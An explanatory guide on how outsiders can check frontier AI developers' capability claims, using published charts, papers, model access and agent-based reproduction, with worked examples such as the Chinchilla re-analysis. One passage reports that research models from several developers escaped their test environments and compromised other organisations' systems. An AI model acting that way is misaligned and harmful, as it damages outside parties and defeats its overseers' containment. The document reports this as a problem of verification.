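# Checking frontier AI capability claims: what outsiders can verify from published charts, papers and model access

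## What a capability claim rests on, and who can see the evidence

A capability claim is a statement by an AI developer about what one of its models can do, how well it can do it, or how fast that ability is improving. Developers make these claims in blog posts, charts, research papers and safety documents. Customers use them to decide what to buy, and governments use them to decide what to regulate. Verification is any check by someone other than the developer that provides evidence about whether a claim is true.

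Capability claims are hard to check because the developer usually holds most of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that this material rarely shows the precise test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Developers have a defensible reason for some of this secrecy. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released internal training figures, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

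### A claim from November 2026

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. According to the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

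No outsider can rerun this test, because the tasks were real jobs inside the company. An earlier post from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success at the time. OpenAI's staff chose the tasks, and its own "agentic classifier", an AI system, judged whether each one had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a human would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

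The mix of tasks also changed over the year, as The Rundown AI noted too, so the rise could come from better models or from better choices about which tasks to delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If researchers increase the share of easy tasks they delegate from 19% to 51%, the overall success rate still rises from 23% to 46%. Real success rates vary about that widely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

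The doubling may still be mostly real progress. To find out, a checker would want the success rate for each type of task in March and in October, or better, results from both generations of agent on the same tasks.

### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's delegated tasks are not a benchmark because the set changes every month. Most published scores do come from benchmarks, but the same model can get different scores depending on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time or length, and the code that marks the answers.

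Published papers often describe the harness only partly. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a pilot audit, scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose about how their evaluations ran. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and those on older, classical benchmarks averaged 0.66. No agent benchmark paper fully specified its harness or gave the cost of a run. The most common fault was identifying the software environment by a label that its owner can later attach to different contents, rather than by a fingerprint of the exact files. Someone who uses the label a year later may therefore run a different test without knowing it.

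*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not try hard enough to bring it out.

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a *base model*. Later training turns the base model into the assistant that the public uses. A claim about a base model, such as the figures Pachocki released, is therefore about a model that customers may never be able to use.

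A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, identified by a name or a date. Product names are less specific. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* points out that a deployed assistant may combine a model with a hidden system prompt, a search index, outside tools, memory, output filters and even human review, so a claim about "the model" may describe the whole system.

Many of the most important claims appear in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how a score in these documents becomes a statement about capability or readiness for release, which a reader can reject even while accepting the score.

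*Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same model, data and procedure. *Replication* means testing the same finding with a new model, new data or a rebuilt method. If a checker runs the developer's own benchmark on the same model snapshot and gets a much lower score, the published score is in doubt. If the scores match but the model does badly on newly written tasks of the same kind, that casts doubt on the wider conclusion but not on the published score.

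Reproduction can also be partial. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, grades each attempt on a scale. A run of the original authors' code that lands just outside the permitted margin scores 7. An attempt that runs out of resources before producing a valid number scores 3. A printed number with no record of a run scores 0 or 1, even if it is correct.

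### What a complete claim specifies

A claim that someone else could test needs eight pieces of information.

| Part of the claim | What the developer should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact version, and whether it is a base model, an assistant or a larger system | The checker tests a different model |
| Tasks | Which tasks, how many, and who chose them | The developer reports only a favourable selection |
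| Metric | What counts as success, and who or what judges it | Partial or doubtful answers count as solved |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and the rule for choosing among them | A best-of-many score passes for a single-try score |
| Tools and computation | Search, code execution, time limits, cost | An expensive run passes for ordinary use |
| Comparison | The earlier model, rival or human group, and the conditions it worked under | One side gets better elicitation than the other |
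| Uncertainty | A standard error or an interval | Readers take noise for progress |
| Tester | Who ran the test, with what access and what interests | Readers take a company's own result for an independent one |

The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score more than a new generation of model does. If a model solves any given task on 20% of its tries, and the tester allows ten tries and counts the task as solved when at least one works, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This calculation assumes that tries are independent and all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain is usually smaller. Either figure is an honest description of the model if the developer says which one it is reporting.

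Readers can easily estimate the uncertainty in a success rate when the developer gives the number of tasks. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The chart in OpenAI's September post omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so neighbouring points on such a chart could differ by 10 percentage points through chance alone.

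Evaluation reports often omit who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model.

Even a claim with all eight parts can go beyond its evidence. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reduces the matter to three questions: what exactly the developer is claiming, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects the two. A model that scores 90% on a medical licensing exam has shown that it can pass such exams, but the claim that it can treat patients needs separate evidence, which a more precise exam score would not provide.

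### Five kinds of claim

The evidence needed depends on what the developer claims. OpenAI's statement about its agents contains three claims, about a rate (46%), a trend (up from 23%), and a process (nobody stepped in). Any one of them could be true while another is false, so it helps to separate them before checking them.

An existence claim holds that a model did some particular thing at least once. One sound instance proves it, and the best evidence is the output itself. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can download those proofs and verify them in minutes without access to the model. Publishing the output also exposes mistakes. The Rundown AI reports that after OpenAI released a larger batch of mathematical results on 6 October 2026,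 the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. An existence claim doesn't show how often the model fails. The opposite claim, that a model *cannot* do something, is much harder to establish, because a model that has failed many times might still succeed under better elicitation.

The evidence for a rate claim, such as "the model solves 80% of X", has to include the failures. A checker needs to know every task the model faced, every attempt that counted, and the rule for marking them. Excluding attempts can distort the rate. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 end unclearly, dropping the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's September figures have this type of exclusion. The effect depends on how many sessions the company dropped and whether hard tasks were more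 likely to end unclearly.

Comparison claims ("better than Y") need the same tasks, the same scoring and equal elicitation on both sides. Headline numbers from different companies seldom meet that standard. The AI developer Anthropic says its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show whose agents are better, because of how Anthropic calculates its number. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on ratings by Claude, and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Developers also compare their new models with their own older ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer infers the risk of a new model from its performance against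 models it has already evaluated. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier evaluation carries over into the new one.

A claim about a trend, such as "progress has sped up", needs several measurements made the same way at different times, and a test against the simpler explanation that the pace has not changed. The research group Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line, to each of four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Testing curves on unused data is more reliable than judging the bend in a chart by eye, because a flexible curve will always follow the points it was fitted to.

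Claims about process, such as "the model did it unaided," are the hardest to check from the finished product. A correct proof looks the same whether the model found it alone on the first try or a mathematician guided it through forty attempts. Checking such a claim requires a record of who wrote the prompts, when people intervened, how many attempts failed, and who chose among the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems built to do research on their own and found that 88% stated where humans entered the process and 67% gave the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them. Only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that would let a reader confirm this. These details can matter a great deal, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention.

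### Levels of access

The person checking a claim may be anyone from a reader of the announcement to an employee with the training logs. The table lists these people from least access to most.

| Level of access | Claims the checker can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published text and charts | Existence, if the output is public; trend, if the figures are | Whether the developer measured correctly |
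| Public interface | Existence, rate and comparison for released models; trends across them | Unreleased models, most base models, how a past result came about |
| Open weights | The same, with exact reproduction and stronger elicitation | The training history; the developer's other models |
| Restricted release | The same as a public interface, for the chosen users only | Repetition by anyone else |
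| Testing before release | Existence, rate and comparison for the coming model | Later changes to the model; most of the company's internal use |
| Assessors working inside the company | All five kinds, as far as the company opens its records | Whatever the company does not show |
| Staff | All five kinds | Independence from the claimant |

Outsiders can learn more from published figures than one might expect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used 13 values that OpenAI had released for its base models to calculate that the models' error in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This calculation can show whether the values fit the change in trend that the chart suggests, but not whether OpenAI measured them properly.

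A public interface is a chat product or a programming connection (API) through which anyone can send requests to a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this level of access among others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published evidence from their own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them. The developer cannot change or withdraw the downloaded copy, and the checker can train it further to look for hidden ability. METR tested one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in 2025.

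In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected customers or researchers. Those users can run good tests, but nobody outside the group can repeat them.

The remaining ways for outsiders to check a claim depend on privileged access, where the developer lets chosen people use unreleased models, see internal data or talk to staff under an agreement. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) described evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the company released it. Such a test can catch an inflated claim before it reaches the public, but the agreement may give the developer a say over what the tester publishes.

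Assessors who work inside a company see far more of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave them a private version of the Risk Report. With this material, METR could examine two claims that Claude users could not: how fast Anthropic's models were improving (a trend claim) and how much of the speed-up came from AI (a process claim).

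METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public saw much less than METR did. Readers can see METR's conclusions and weigh its reputation, but they cannot retrace most of the reasoning. Full access does not settle every question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite unsure about it.

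Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences explicit. At the lower levels an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. METR has since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but a visit in which the company decides what to show is still far from enough to rule out deception.

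### How much the public documents support

Most people who read a capability claim have only the published documents. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Archie Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to score whether a reader could validate a claim using only the information released alongside it. The audit covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Readers could validate 21% of the claims, or about 13. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test protocol was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to the context of the evaluation.

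A developer can fix ambiguous wording by rewriting a sentence, and an incomplete protocol by adding an appendix that lists the eight parts in the table above. Lack of access is harder to fix, because the developer would have to release tasks, logs or a model that it may have commercial or security reasons to keep private. If most of these failures are in wording or protocol, developers could make many more of their claims checkable with very little work.

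An audit of 61 claims supports only a rough conclusion. If Chaudhury had drawn the claims at random, the 95% interval around 21% would run from about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the claims came from only 16 documents and those from the same document tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Ranking developers by these results would be a mistake, because each has only about five claims and a single claim moves a company's score by about 20 points. The audit also does not measure how many of the claims are true, since a claim that readers cannot verify may still be accurate.

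The audit supports the conclusion that readers must take a clear majority of the claims in its sample on trust. A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, also found that most claims were not well supported. *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the lowest share of well-supported claims, at 26.3%. Both the audit's 21% and this study's 38% are well below half, but the gap between them may come from the rubric alone, since the two studies use different scales and different documents.

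In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz's examples are results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments, which check whether a model stays within the environment set up for it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but adds that outsiders had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened."

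These are existence claims. A single published proof can settle such a claim, but the evidence of an intrusion is in private logs. Holz's wording is slightly too strong for one of the cases. Tech Policy Press reports that Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI test had broken into, detected and contained the intrusion by itself. OpenAI took five more days to connect the intrusion to its own testing.

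## Re-analysing a published chart or paper

With only the published documents, and without the developer's permission, an outsider can recover the numbers behind a chart and test whether they support the conclusion. If a paper describes its method in enough detail, the outsider can also rebuild the method and test whether it works for them.

### Recovering data from a chart

Developers sometimes publish the values behind a chart, as OpenAI did with its 2026 loss figures, but more often they publish only the picture. A chart inside a PDF is usually a vector graphic, a list of drawing instructions that includes the coordinates of every point, which a script can extract. Charts in blog posts are often plain images, so the checker has to mark each point by hand in a digitising tool and note its pixel position. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification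 of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, report that hand-marking is precise to two or three significant figures and their automatic extraction from vector files to three or four. When they compared a set of recovered charts with the original data, the median error was about 0.09%.

Coordinates are positions on a page, and the checker has to convert them into data values. Two places on the axis with known values are enough. Call their positions *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their values *v*₁ and *v*₂. On a linear axis, a data point at position *p* has the value

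*v* = *v*₁ + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) × (*p* − *p*₁)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the value is

*v* = *v*₁ × (*v*₂/*v*₁)^((*p* − *p*₁)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁))

A chart in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper can be used to practise reading values from axis positions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the chart's data, and a Shape of Code blog post, also called *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), lists the axis positions used. Model size is on the vertical axis, which is logarithmic, with 10 billion parameters at position 124.290 and 1 billion at 221.707. A point at 190.0 is 67.5% of the way from the first label to the second, so the model has 10 billion × 0.1^0.675, or about 2.1 billion, parameters. The linear formula would wrongly give 3.9 billion.

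The same numbers give the reading error. A factor of ten covers 97.4 units on this logarithmic axis, so misreading a position by one unit changes the value by a factor of 10^(1/97.4), or 2.4%, wherever the point lies. On a linear axis that runs from 0 to 100% over 400 pixels, a one-pixel error is always 0.25 percentage points, which hardly matters for a score of 80% but is an eighth of a score of 2%.

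Wrong reference points do more damage, because they distort every value. The Shape of Code author assumed that a dashed line on the Chinchilla chart marked 40 billion parameters, and calibrated the axis using that line and the top of the axis, at 100 billion. The resulting model sizes differed by about 10% from those extracted by Besiroglu and colleagues. The author first suspected their own mistake, then blamed the label positions Besiroglu and colleagues had used, but the line was really at 39.554 billion. This 1% error grew because the two references were close together near the top of a long axis. With that calibration, a model of 100 million parameters near the bottom comes out at 109 million. Checkers can avoid this by choosing references far apart and testing the calibration on a third label.

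The last step is to refit the developer's curve to the recovered points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer says its models' error rate halves with every tenfold increase in training computation. The chart shows error rates of 40%, 25%, 17% and 11% at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations. A straight line fitted to the logarithms has a slope of −0.185, and 10^(−0.185) is 0.65, so the error rate falls by 35% per tenfold increase. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 38%, well short of half. Errors in reading the chart cannot explain the gap, because moving both end points by half a percentage point in the developer's favour only raises the fall to 36%.

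### The Chinchilla re-analysis

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Other developers used the result to plan their own training runs. DeepMind reached it by three methods, one of which fitted this formula:

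*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss (the model's average error in predicting text), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

DeepMind had not released the results of the individual training runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of them from a scatter plot that showed model size and computation by position and loss by colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could read the loss only to within about 0.01. They left out five unusual runs with very little text per parameter, and showed in an appendix that including them did not change the conclusions.

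| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| *a* = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.5126 (0.02) |

The last row matters most in practice. The best model size grows in proportion to computation raised to the power *a*, so a value of 0.5 means that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20. The original figure conflicted with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla's own training, which used about 20 tokens per parameter.

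DeepMind's published confidence interval for *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018 from 240 runs, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as much data. DeepMind would have needed to train about 600,000 models, but it trained fewer than 500.

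After the first version of the re-analysis appeared, one of the original lead authors confirmed the cause. DeepMind's fitting program chose parameters by minimising the error, but it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the value being minimised hundreds of times smaller, so further improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold and it stopped early. The refits to resampled data, which DeepMind used to find the interval, also stopped early. Each ended close to its starting point, so the results were almost identical.

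Rounding caused a separate problem. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a training set of 10¹¹ tokens, the rounded value makes the data term of the formula about 13% too large. Besiroglu and colleagues found the precise value by downloading the source files, which are public for many papers and often contain more than the PDF.

In 2026, Sun and Xiao tested whether errors in reading the chart had caused the wide interval. They extracted 115 points from a different figure in the same paper, which plots loss on an axis instead of by colour. Their interval for *a* was 0.045 wide, close to the earlier result. The mistake affected the fitted formula and its stated precision, but DeepMind's main advice held up in both re-analyses, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

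Anyone repeating such a fit can make the same mistake. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual method, which runs the optimiser from every point on a grid (4,500 starting points for this formula) and keeps the best fit. This method still averages the errors and uses the optimiser's default settings, so a careful checker repeats the fit with a stricter stopping rule and confirms that the parameters do not change.

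### Charts that mislead

Some charts mislead even though every number on them is correct, usually because an axis doesn't start at zero. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its bar chart for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had a vertical axis that started at about 70%. The new model scored 80.9% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. The new model's bar is therefore about 2.4 times as tall as Opus 4.1's, though its score is only 9% higher. Cutting the axis makes small differences easier to see, which is reasonable for points or lines, but readers judge bars by their length.

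Readers can't tell how much computation an improvement required if a chart's logarithmic axis has no numbers. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its o1 model with two charts on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with computation. The horizontal axes were labelled "log scale" but had no values. Moving five points to the right would mean 32 times as much computation if neighbouring points were a factor of two apart, and 100,000 times as much if they were a factor of ten apart. Readers can't work out the spacing by measuring the charts, because the calibration formula needs two known values.

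In February 2025, the developer xAI published a chart comparing Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition. The bars for Grok 3 had a lighter section on top, which showed its score when it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. The bar for o3-mini-high showed only single attempts, on which it scored higher than Grok 3. Taking the most common answer helps a model whose wrong answers are scattered, because a correct answer that appears in only 40% of attempts can still be the most common one nearly every time. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts comparing its own models, which is a fair complaint about OpenAI, but xAI's comparison was still unequal.

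Some bars in the charts OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 did not match their labels. According to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025), a bar for 69.1% was the same height as one for 30.8%, and a bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0% was shorter than the one for 47.4%. In that case the label was wrong, and OpenAI corrected GPT-5's deception rate from 50% to 16.5%, as Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises*. The error had made GPT-5 look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to deceive. A checker can find such mistakes in a minute by dividing each bar's height by its label. On an accurate chart whose axis starts at zero, the ratio is the same for every bar.

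### Rebuilding a method from a paper

Outsiders can use chart data to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the developer's results, but they have to run the method again to check the results themselves. Three well-known disputes show how much these checks depend on what the developer releases.

#### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper described the algorithm but did not include the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and the molecules they could submit. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, because *Nature*'s policy normally requires authors to share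 code. The journal defended its exception partly on biosecurity grounds. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024, and made the trained parameters available to academics on request for non-commercial use.

Meanwhile, other groups had started rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Baidu released HelixFold3, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, and a team at MIT released Boltz-1 with code and parameters that companies could also use. They reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on many tasks. Ligo Biosciences, another start-up, said it had to correct apparent errors in the published description before its version would train properly. These replications are good evidence that the method works, but they could not confirm AlphaFold 3's exact scores, which required DeepMind's own model.

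The rebuilds also weaken the security argument for withholding code, if competent teams can manage without it. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools when the developer has published only part of the method.

#### Google's chip-placement paper

In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours. The team said the layouts matched or beat those of human experts. Much of the evidence came from Google's own AI chips, whose designs are secret. Google released some code in 2022, but critics could not obtain the pre-trained model or the chip designs used for training and testing. Google also supplied one important component only in compiled form,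 so outsiders had to work out what it did from its behaviour.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public chip designs. In their 2023 paper, simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's system on the measure that system optimises, and a commercial tool generally produced better final layouts. They also found that Google's system benefited from starting positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear. Kahng had praised Google's work in a 2021 *Nature* commentary, which the journal retracted in 2023.

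Google's authors replied in 2024 that this was not a test of their method. They said the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the system first practises on other chips. They also said the team had used far less computation, stopped training too early and chosen outdated chip designs. The critics pointed out that, according to Google's own code repository, training from scratch gave comparable results on a public example. *Nature* investigated, let the paper stand and published an addendum. Google released a pre-trained model and said it had used the method in several generations of its chips.

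The San Diego results are strong evidence that the public version, trained from scratch, is no better on public designs than alternatives that need little computing. They are much weaker evidence about how a pre-trained system performs on Google's chips. In its reply, Google explains why the critics' test might have failed but doesn't give outsiders the data to run a better one. Both sides could accept a test in which a neutral group pre-trains the system as Google recommends and compares it with the best alternatives on modern designs that everyone can inspect. Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on Google's word that the method beats human experts.

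#### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the parameters of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone could rerun the benchmarks. It was harder to check DeepSeek's claim that an early version, R1-Zero, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek had described the training method but had not released the training data or the full code.

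Outside groups began rebuilding DeepSeek's work within days. A group at Berkeley trained a small model on a number puzzle for about $30 and saw it begin to search for answers and check them. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to recreate the missing data and code, and later released a small model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's. However, Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's base model already produced some self-correction before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a quirk in the training algorithm encouraged longer answers, especially when they were wrong, so the increase in answer length was weaker evidence of improved reasoning than it had seemed.

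*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after review by eight experts, making R1 the first major language model to go through peer review at a leading journal. In response to the review, DeepSeek added details about its data and safety tests, and put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The suspicion that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models also came up in the review. DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately but said its web data might contain such text, and reviewers could not determine whether R1 had learned from it without seeing the data. The suspicion matters less given the successful rebuilds, which show that the method works for other people, whatever was in DeepSeek's training set.

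*Nature*'s reviewers also approved AlphaFold 3 and the chip paper, but peer review added less to those two. Outsiders could reproduce R1's scores immediately because its parameters were released, while the chip dispute was still unresolved three years after publication.

### What AI agents can reproduce

Rebuilding a paper's method once took experts weeks, so few people did it. AI agents are reducing the work, but by how much depends on what the original researchers released.

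Agents can rerun working code almost perfectly. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data from 39 published studies and asked them to reproduce specific results. The best agent got all 39 right, and four others missed only one. All of the studies were already known to be reproducible, so these scores don't show how often published work can be reproduced. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. The real saving is probably larger, because a fifth of those working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

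AI agents reproduce far fewer results when part of the material is missing. *RECLAIM* chose one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. With code, data and trained parameters available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best score fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code from the paper's description. The agents usually gave up early, and failed attempts used 29% of the computing budget on average. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without testing any part of it against the paper's numbers. People also find this work hard. In one long-running effort that *RECLAIM* cites, a researcher working without the authors' code reproduced 162 of 255 papers.

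*RECLAIM* tested mostly small open-weight models, so its figures understate what the best agents could do in late 2026. Older results are even less informative. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2025 scored 21.0% and human experts scored 41.4%, though the experts attempted only three of the papers. In astrophysics, the best model in *ReplicationBench* (2025) averaged 22%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that almost all such results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

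Newer models have not closed the gap completely. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), by the company UniPat AI, tested ten agent configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, on 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The tasks require agents to operate specialised simulation software. The best configuration fully reproduced 13 tasks, or 14%, although the highest average for partial progress was 59%. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that recent papers are harder for agents than older ones. It suggests this is because models have seen less about them in training and because new experiments need more computation. Both reasons apply strongly to frontier AI research, which is what someone checking capability claims wants to reproduce.

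An agent's success in reproducing a result is much stronger evidence than its failure. Suppose a checker thinks a result has an 80% chance of being sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and wrongly "reproduces" 2% of unsound ones. A success raises the chance that the result is sound to about 99%, while a failure lowers it only to 71%. To keep false successes rare, the checker has to look at the logs rather than the agent's summary, as *RECLAIM*'s grader does. *PAPERBENCHX* deletes the agent's results and reruns its whole workflow in a clean environment.

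Groups have also begun to check conference papers in bulk, with results that look contradictory. Three of them examined papers from ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference:

- *ReproBridge* (2026) found that 70.3% of 1,463 results from 36 papers came out numerically compatible with the published values.
- Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, described a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266, or 12%, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%.
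- SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed checks of 105 papers chosen for oral presentation, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Only 8 had more than 80% of their claims reproduced.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. *ReproBridge* counted individual numbers, and only in papers with usable code that didn't need excessive computation or access to closed models. SAI counted whole papers and required nearly all of a paper's claims to hold up. Missing files, broken software and withdrawn models all lower SAI's score without making a claim false. None of these percentages estimates how many papers are wrong.

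Agents can also compare a paper with its code without rerunning the experiments. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) did this for 100 papers, 87 of which had retrievable code. The system reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% when they included trivial ones. In economics, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a similar check on 4,452 sets of published code and data and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. At that scale even a low rate of false alarms produces many unfair accusations, so a person should confirm each finding before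 it is published. Some of the supposed refutations at the ICML event turned out to be wrong on review, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

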